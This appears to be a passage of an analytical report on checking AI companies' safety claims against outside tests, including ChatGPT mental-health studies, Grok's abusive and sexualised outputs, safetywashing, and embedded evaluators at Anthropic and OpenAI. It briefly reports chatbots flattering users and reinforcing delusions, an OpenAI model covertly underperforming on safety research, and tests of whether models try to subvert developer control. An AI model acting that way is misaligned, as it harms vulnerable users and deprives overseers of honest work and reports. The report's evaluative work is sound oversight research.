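Adler called the new figures a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had not compared them with figures from earlier months. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reworded reprint of the essay, includes his proposal that OpenAI report on mental health regularly, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. He also argued against taking the company's word, because that spring OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced delusions, and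 later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy. Adler thought such a test would have cost less than $10 in computing.

OpenAI had published before-and-after figures for ChatGPT's answers, but not for the share of users in distress. Earlier figures on users would have been useful, but they wouldn't have shown whether the fixes worked. If millions of new users came to ChatGPT for help with homework, the share in distress would fall even if nobody was better off. The share could also stay level while ChatGPT's answers improved. The most useful missing number is how often, month by month, ChatGPT responded badly to people in distress in real conversations.

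### Two tests from before the update

In late August 2025, a team from Columbia University and elsewhere tested how three versions of ChatGPT respond to messages reflecting symptoms of psychosis. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) used a standard clinical interview to write 79 messages with symptoms such as paranoia, grandiosity and hallucinations. They matched each one with an ordinary message of similar length and style, then sent all 158 to each version, using a fresh session for every message. Clinicians who did not know which version had written which answer rated the answers as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

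With the paid version of GPT-5, the odds of a worse rating were 9 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones. They were 14 times as high with GPT-4o and 43 times as high with the free version of ChatGPT. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes the first figure as "nine times the rate", but odds and rates are different. If 10% of ordinary messages drew a flawed answer, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that 50% of psychotic ones did, which is five times the rate. An odds ratio of 43 would mean about 83%.

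Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan (*ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, 2026) that the difference between GPT-4o and the paid GPT-5 was not statistically significant. Both figures have wide uncertainty, so GPT-5 may have been somewhat better, but the test gives little evidence that replacing GPT-4o had solved the problem. Jutla also pointed out that only 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users pay for it, so more than nine in ten had the free version, which had the worst result.

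The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time.

The test is better evidence that GPT-5 had not greatly improved on these subjects than that it was "actually worse" than its predecessor, as a Futurism headline said. With 120 prompts, a difference of 11 could well be chance.

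OpenAI replied that the Center had used the developer interface, not ChatGPT, and had run its test before the October changes, as Landymore reported in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. The point about timing is fair and also applies to the Columbia study, so neither test can refute what Altman said about ChatGPT in mid-October.

### ChatGPT and the developer interface compared

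Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 behave differently in ChatGPT than through the developer interface (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*). They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through each interface. Another AI model played a user who was manic, absorbed in a conspiracy theory or excited about a dubious scientific idea. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

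GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, so OpenAI was right that the interface can distort a test. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed, so a test through the developer interface would have slightly understated that version's harmful behaviour in ChatGPT.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. The later timing is an improvement because a user who keeps developing a delusion needs help more at the end than at the beginning. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it disagreed.

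Kirgis and colleagues also compared their developer-interface results from mid-August and early October for the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in the testing probably doesn't explain the shift. OpenAI's 3 October update may explain it. If so, this comparison is the nearest thing to an independent before-and-after test of OpenAI's fix. But OpenAI could have made other changes in those weeks under the same product name.

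### What 2026 studies found in newer models

The best evidence for Altman's claim comes from a study of a model that OpenAI released two months after the claim. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) started with a long conversation in which a chatbot reinforced a delusion. To produce it, a researcher used ChatGPT in September 2025, before the update, and posed as a depressed and isolated man who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, GPT-5 went along with the belief, adopted a name, claimed to be conscious and helped the man keep a log of evidence.

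In December, the researchers gave this conversation to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side, then sent up to 16 more messages on subjects such as stopping medication and cutting off family. People who did not know which model had answered scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

| Model | Risk (lower is better) | Safety (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant (OpenAI) | 0.12 | 2.35 |
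| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version (OpenAI) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 1.91 | 0.33 |

These averages include replies the models gave after seeing only part of the conversation or none of it. GPT-4o became much riskier as it saw more of the conversation, whereas GPT-5.2 became safer. This matters because most reported cases of delusion developed over very long exchanges, where OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken. The study covers only one delusion, and the researchers collected most answers only once and through the developer interface. But the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o is too wide for those limits to explain.

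Results on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs are less encouraging. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reran the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts on GPT-5 and its two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

| Share of answers judged harmful | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
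| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |

Both newer models did worse than GPT-5 on all three subjects. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental-health chatbot that did better than the GPT models in the same study. That gave them a reason to make OpenAI's models look bad, but no reason to make GPT-5.1 look worse than GPT-5.

The Center had judged more than half of GPT-5's answers to these prompts harmful, a far higher share than Stamatis and colleagues found. The two groups must have judged answers differently or tested different versions of GPT-5, so neither set of percentages reliably measures how often GPT-5 gives harmful answers. The newer study also tested GPT-5 through the developer interface, which lacks the extra safeguards that OpenAI builds into ChatGPT.

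The same models did nearly perfectly on two other tests in the study, one of plainly unsafe requests and one of repeated attempts to obtain information about suicide or self-harm. The remaining failures seem concentrated in less obviously dangerous requests. In 2026, OpenAI similarly said that recognising risk that only becomes clear over time is a "difficult, long-term challenge" for its own systems, because the signs can be subtle and spread over many messages.

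Better answers should mean less harm, but none of these studies followed actual users. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* comes closer by searching patient records at a US medical institution. It found a high number of cases after GPT-4o's release in which a chatbot appeared to have worsened psychosis. The study can't show that GPT-4o was the cause, and doctors may have begun to ask about chatbots more often after the news reports.

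### Grok's abusive posts and sexualised images

Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst scores in the test by Nicholls and colleagues, but the fixes xAI announced for Grok concerned other harms. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Elon Musk said Grok had been too eager to please users and that xAI was addressing this. The company later apologised and blamed a software change that had altered Grok's instructions, rather than the underlying model.

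Outsiders could see at once whether Grok was still posting abuse, because its replies on X are public. It was harder to tell whether the fix would last. The New York Times had tested Grok's political answers and found that its behaviour could change a lot when xAI edited a few lines of instructions, so another edit could bring an old fault back.

In the second case, around the turn of 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and warned that people who used it to create illegal material would face consequences. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes for all users, including paying customers.

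Reuters began a retest within days. Its reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often stating that the person had not consented. Grok complied with most of the requests, and with a smaller majority in a second round later that month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests. xAI responded to the reporters' detailed questions only with a stock reply that dismissed the press.

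Reuters also found that Grok's public account was producing far fewer such images than before. X's announcement had been about that account, and the fix worked there, but it did much less for people whose pictures users altered in private chats. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations in January 2026. Unlike Reuters, they can demand internal records from X.

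### Why one promise was easier to check

X had promised to stop a specific act, and a reporter can usually tell from a picture whether Grok has done it. Altman's promise about "serious mental health issues" was much broader. Judging an answer to someone with psychosis takes clinical training, and the answer may look harmless to someone who hasn't read the hundred messages before it.

Independent tests also take time to publish. Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT in August 2025, and *JAMA Psychiatry* published their results in March 2026. By then, OpenAI had released at least two newer versions, according to Psychiatric News Alert. Outsiders can count what Grok's account posts on X at any time, but only the companies can say how often their fixes fail in private conversations with Grok or ChatGPT.

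## Why the statements and the measurements differ

A company leader and an outside tester can disagree about the same system even when both are honest and careful. The disagreement usually has several causes, and most of them make the company's figure look better or the tester's look worse, so their effects add up.

### Different definitions

Companies tend to fix the faults that embarrass them. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about how developers test their models, and one said that companies worry about their reputations and so "tend to be very focused on toxicity" and less concerned about bias. A company may therefore train a model not to state prejudice outright but leave the covert bias that outsiders measure. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect study of OpenAI's models is the clearest example.

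The formula used can matter as much as the wording. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared two measures of calibration. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time but always says it is 80% sure, while model B is right half the time and says it is 50% sure. Only B is perfectly calibrated, but A has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.25, where lower is better) because the score also depends on accuracy. Across the chat models in the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. A company that used the Brier score could announce better calibration when its model had only learned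 more facts.

### Different conditions

Companies usually test a product in its intended use, with its safeguards on. Outsiders test the version they can get, and many try to make it fail. These differences can affect the results. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 was rarely toxic under ordinary instructions but almost always toxic under hostile ones. In *HalluHard*, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate. In the Columbia study of psychotic messages, the free version of ChatGPT did worse than the paid one.

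Outsiders could settle many of these disputes by repeating the company's own test, but companies seldom publish enough detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. Twelve published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, and only IBM did so for tests of risks.

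Even on a public leaderboard, the model with the high score may not be the one customers get. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one the company offered to software developers.

### Rates and head counts

Companies usually report failures as a rate, while critics often report the number of people or cases. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, a low rate and a large number can describe the same facts. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people.

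The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus cites a database of lawyers caught out by AI hallucinations, which grew from 112 cases to 914 in less than a year. This supports his view that hallucination was still a serious problem, but it doesn't show that models were hallucinating more often. If an error rate halves while use grows tenfold, the number of errors rises fivefold. Courts may also have become better at spotting invented case law.

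Converting a failure rate into a number of failures requires knowing how much people use the model. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored gave detailed usage figures for its main model.

### Training towards known tests

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A test covers a small sample of the situations a model will encounter. At first, a high score is good evidence of how the model will do in the others. Once developers aim for the score, they can raise it by training the model for what the test contains, and the score becomes weaker evidence of how the model will do elsewhere.

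Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

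Some companies could also choose which score to publish. Chatbot Arena let them test several unreleased versions in private and withdraw the results they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4.

Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. The researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed, so voters may also have really preferred the one that scored highest. It is unclear from the paper's simulations how much private testing helps, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in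 another.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Chatbot Arena, and they disclosed this. They also accept that there are good reasons to allow some private testing. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not which are safe. The study therefore shows how companies can benefit from choosing their best score, but not that they have done this with safety tests.

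A safety score can also rise when nobody has worked on safety. Ren and colleagues scored 26 chat models on general ability, using 12 standard tests, and checked how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
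|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It does not prefer stereotyped sentences | 29% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It does not fill gaps with stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | It does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked models' general ability. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. It criticises Google DeepMind for reporting results on a version of the BBQ bias test in which the text supplies the answer, so a model can do well by reading carefully.

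Most of the researchers belong to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with a stake in what counts as safety research. Their argument may mean that a company deserves less credit for its safety work when it reports a higher TruthfulQA score, but users still benefit from a more truthful model, whatever caused the improvement.

The table only partly supports Suleyman's view that developers can align larger models better. More capable models did better on truthfulness, but not clearly better on bias, and they were more sycophantic. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

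OpenAI's test of ChatGPT's mental-health answers is the clearest example of the problem among the company claims, because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to grade it. There is less evidence that companies train on the test questions themselves. On AA-Omniscience, models score about the same on public and private questions. But none of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

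### Selective reporting

Companies choose which of their results to publish. Good results on a model's abilities help sell it, while results on its risks can help someone sue the company. Twelve of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored published results on ability, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked, which outsiders need to check a company's claim that it has fixed a problem.

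The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, partly because the researchers contacted different companies. All nine companies with scores in both years submitted a report in 2024, and seven of them did in 2025.

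Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They graded how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias and privacy, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enough to understand the test properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

This comparison favours third parties, because a developer's report gets a zero for every subject it omits, whereas researchers who publish a study of bias have necessarily measured it. The grades also measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the test.

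Developers' reporting on bias has become less detailed, though not steadily. The average grade for this reporting fell from 1.5 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 for those released in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

One interviewee from a commercial developer said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". This is the most direct evidence that companies withhold results on purpose, but it comes from one anonymous person. A missing result may also mean that the company never ran the test. Omissions matter because they can leave a claim without supporting figures, as when Amazon replied to the 2019 face-analysis study by claiming similar accuracy across ethnic groups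 without giving any error rates.

### Financial interest

A company gains when people believe good news about its products. The best measurements of how much this incentive affects research come from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, written for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical studies. The review drew on 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

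Trials of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the product when its manufacturer had sponsored them (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other trials had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The conclusions of sponsored trials were also less likely to agree with their results (risk ratio 0.83), though this figure comes from only six papers.

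The usual checks for flaws in a trial did not explain the difference. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as framing the question, selecting which results to report and choosing how to describe them. An AI company can do the same when it chooses a test, a threshold and a headline figure.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

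In medicine, the Cochrane reviewers could not combine 19 papers on the size of the effects, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, so their review shows that sponsors get favourable results more often but not how much they exaggerate. One exception to the pattern is animal studies of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), in which researchers without industry money found larger benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The industry-sponsored papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though this difference could be due to chance.

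The comparison between drug trials and AI is loose. The medical reviewers compared one set of trials with another, while an AI leader's remark and an outside test often concern different versions of a product and different definitions of the problem. Drug companies may also sponsor trials mainly of products they have good reason to think will work, which would raise their success rate without any bias in the trials. And AI companies' own figures don't always favor them. Two rivals scored higher than Claude on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness.

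The motive is clearest in Huang's statement that AI was "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder reports that the interview came out after shares in Meta, Amazon and Google, Nvidia's biggest customers, had fallen because the companies planned to spend even more on AI. Investors who believed AI had become reliable would worry less about that spending, so Huang had a reason to exaggerate, but the timing doesn't show that this was why he said it.

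### Faults in outside tests

Outside tests also have errors, which often make a system look worse than it is. Prompts can push a model towards the fault being tested for, as the Washington Post's 30-word limit and other instructions did with GPT-5.5's political answers.

Some tests cover a model that the company has since changed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, tested GPT-5 before OpenAI's October 2025 update.

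Publication delay has a similar effect. Wan and colleagues chose the models in May 2025 and published in December, so OpenAI's score is for o3, although the company had released GPT-5 in August. Part of the delay made the index fairer and more accurate. The researchers sent each company its provisional score, and the companies corrected or clarified an average of about 19 items each, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

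Automatic graders make mistakes that can look like faults in the model. For example, after DeepMind reduced its own model's toxicity, most of the very high toxicity scores that remained were false alarms.

Some testers can benefit from finding problems. Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers who found newer GPT models worse on self-harm, sells a competing chatbot. Alarming results also help campaign groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate get attention. Auditors can have the opposite incentive when the companies they examine pay them. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies may shop around for a favourable auditor, and they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and depend less on those companies' fees.

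Outsiders also choose which systems to test. Reuel and colleagues found that most third-party studies examine American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. A well-known company will therefore get more bad results than an obscure one with an equally faulty model.

### How remarks travel

People speak more loosely than they write. On its web page about hallucination, OpenAI claimed only a large reduction, while Huang said in an interview that the problem was gone.

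Headlines can remove a speaker's hedges, as Business Today's did with Dario Amodei's comparison of models and people. They can also overstate test results, as Futurism's did when it called GPT-5 "actually worse" than GPT-4o.

Marcus blames editors as well as executives. He argues that chief executives face no consequences for making bold promises, and that newspapers repeat those promises without mentioning conflicts of interest or how earlier predictions turned out. This is a critic's opinion, and a few headlines can't show how often the press leaves out executives' caveats.

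### Which causes have the best evidence

Differences in definitions and conditions are the best-supported explanations, because researchers have changed the definitions and conditions while keeping the model the same. Arithmetic explains the difference between rates and head counts.

The evidence for training towards tests is good for Chatbot Arena but weaker for safety claims. The evidence on selective reporting clearly shows gaps in what companies publish, but not the reasons for them. The effect of financial interest is well established in medicine but is only a reasonable inference in AI.

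Intent to mislead is conjecture, because no evidence has emerged that the leaders discussed here knew their claims were false, such as an internal test result that contradicted them. The closest evidence is Jim Cramer's second-hand account that Huang put AI's accuracy at about 90%. If Cramer is right, Huang knew that AI still made mistakes, but he could have chosen his words carelessly on CNBC.

Most of the gaps can be explained without dishonesty. A company that tests its product under favourable conditions and defines success itself will usually get better results than a critic looking for failures.

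## How an outsider can weigh such a statement

An outsider can ask how likely a company leader would have been to say a safety problem was solved if it had not been. If the leader would have said so either way, the statement is not evidence that the problem is solved, even if it is sincere. This question is usually more useful than asking whether the leader is lying, because leaders can be honest and still wrong about their own systems.

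The example in the steps below is Sam Altman's October 2025 statement that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" in ChatGPT.

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false. Almost any improvement counts as mitigation. A testable version is that ChatGPT gives harmful answers to people with signs of psychosis less than half as often as it did in August. If the speaker set no threshold, the reader should pick one that suits what the speaker used the claim for. Altman used his to justify looser rules, so an improvement of a few per cent would not be enough.
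2. Find the model, date, definition and conditions of use. Altman named only ChatGPT. OpenAI's later documents supplied most of the rest, including an update to the default model on 3 October.
3. Look for a company figure. OpenAI estimated that unacceptable answers in real conversations with signs of psychosis or mania had fallen by 65%, which meets the threshold if one accepts OpenAI's idea of an unacceptable answer.
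4. Look for an independent figure for the same version and conditions. The outside tests that made the news predated the update. The Princeton comparison of August with October supports Altman, but it used only 14 opening messages and the developer interface.
5. Ask what the speaker would have said if the problem had remained. Altman wanted to relax ChatGPT's restrictions and needed a reason, so he might well have said the same thing on weak evidence. On the other hand, newspapers were already reporting suicides, which made a false reassurance risky.

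The reader should take the first two steps before looking at any results. Someone who already knows the scores can usually find a definition that supports the side they favour. People on both sides could do this with Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about hallucinations.

### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses the probability that the belief is true before seeing the evidence, and the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the belief is true and if it is false. The numbers here are invented.

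Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has fixed a problem. The company would announce a fix 90% of the time if it had one and 50% of the time if it did not. When it makes the announcement, the chance that the problem is fixed becomes

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such problems, companies have fixed 300 and announce 270 of those fixes. They also announce fixes for 350 of the 700 problems they have not fixed. Of the 620 announcements, 270 are true, or about 44%.

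Now an outside tester checks the system with a test that a fixed system passes 90% of the time and an unfixed one 10%. Among the 620 announced fixes, 243 real ones and 35 false ones would pass, so a pass would raise the chance that the fix is real to 87%, and a failure would lower it to 8%.

Passing the test is much stronger evidence of a fix than the announcement, because a pass is nine times as likely if the fix is real as if it is not, while the announcement is only 1.8 times as likely. The next table shows how the results change with the company's readiness to claim a fix it did not have.

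| Chance of the claim if the problem remained | After the claim | After the claim and a passed test | After the claim and a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 97% | 30% |
| 50% | 44% | 87% | 8% |
| 90% | 30% | 79% | 5% |

In the last row, the speaker would make the claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, so hearing it leaves the reader's estimate at 30% and only the test changes it. In the first row, the company is so careful that its claim is evidence as strong as the outside test.

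A company's silence can also be evidence. With the original numbers, companies make no announcement about 380 of the 1,000 problems, and only 30 of those 380 are fixed. So if a company that usually announces its successes says nothing about a known fault, the chance that it has fixed the fault drops from 30% to 8%.

The 30% starting point is a matter of judgement, and another reader might start at 60%. After the announcement, the two readers would be at 44% and 73%, almost as far apart as before. After a passed test, they would be at 87% and 96%. People who disagree about a company's honesty can therefore reach similar estimates if someone runs a good test.

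A chief executive's remark and the company's own figure often rest on the same internal test, so a reader who multiplies the odds once for each counts that test twice. A weak test should get a smaller ratio. If a retest uses only the prompts that failed before, the company could have blocked those prompts without fixing the underlying fault. If an unfixed system would pass such a test 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the fault is fixed from 44% to only 54%.

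Selective publication weakens the evidence from a good test in the same way. Suppose a company commissions three tests, each as good as the one above and with independent errors, and publishes only the passes. An unfixed system has a 27% chance of passing at least one, so a published pass leaves the reader 74% confident that the system is fixed, instead of 87%. With ten tests, the reader would be 54% confident. Readers have good reason to ask how many tests were run, because they can't do this calculation without that number.

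### Evidence that deserves more weight

A statement is more credible when something would discourage the company from making it if it were false. Specific numbers have this effect because other people can measure the same thing. A company with a competent lawyer will be more careful about publishing a figure than a vague description, though Workado's "98 percent" shows that numbers are no guarantee.

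A company's claim is more credible when it publishes its test method, because outsiders can repeat the test and check whether the company chose conditions that favored it. Anthropic published the method for its political test and OpenAI did not, which is a reason to trust Anthropic's figure more, though both companies evaluated their own models.

The speaker's record, which Marcus wants newspapers to report, helps with the hardest number in the calculation, the chance of a false claim.

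An admission against interest is a statement that hurts the company making it, so companies have little reason to invent one. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The next month OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fault exists, and that a company would report it 20% of the time if it exists and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it doesn't. A report then raises the chance that the fault exists to about 90%, even though most companies with the fault would not report it.

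A company's statement deserves extra trust only where it admits something damaging to the company. Anthropic also called the impact of Claude's actions minimal, which deserves no more trust than any ordinary company claim. An admission may also come late. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap and had changed its rating of a chemical and biological risk as a result. The disclosure is believable, but it means that the earlier, more favourable rating was wrong for reasons that nobody outside the company could have seen.

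Sometimes an outsider can't tell whether a statement serves the company's interest or goes against it. When Anthropic says that AI is speeding up its own research, it is both warning of a danger and advertising its product. In that case, the outsider needs somebody who can look at the evidence.

### METR inside Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished product misses risks that arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and also misses risks that depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. During 2026 some evaluators began working inside the companies, and their first results include a direct check of one company's public wording.

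In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in that version. Its central estimate of the research speedup was just below a factor of 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

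METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been literally true, but a reader could take it to mean that the acceleration was well below two.

The line mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

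Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

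METR's figure compares the pace of improvement with an earlier period, whatever the cause, while Anthropic's August claim was about how much AI speeds up its research. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

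Readers can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

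People disagree about how far to trust METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and has close social ties to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with some AI company employees, connections that might require an accountant to step aside.

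These objections would be stronger if METR had approved everything Anthropic wrote. METR depends on Anthropic for access but still published a less favourable conclusion than the company's, so that conclusion is also something of an admission against interest. A finding that all was well would deserve more doubt. As far as its announcements show, METR also does not get most of its money from one company's fees. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

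### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Outsiders can check this promise against the contracts. On 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, apart from computing and equipment on site.

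Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will test, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Testing that claim follows the first step of the procedure above, since one confirmed attempt would refute it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work.

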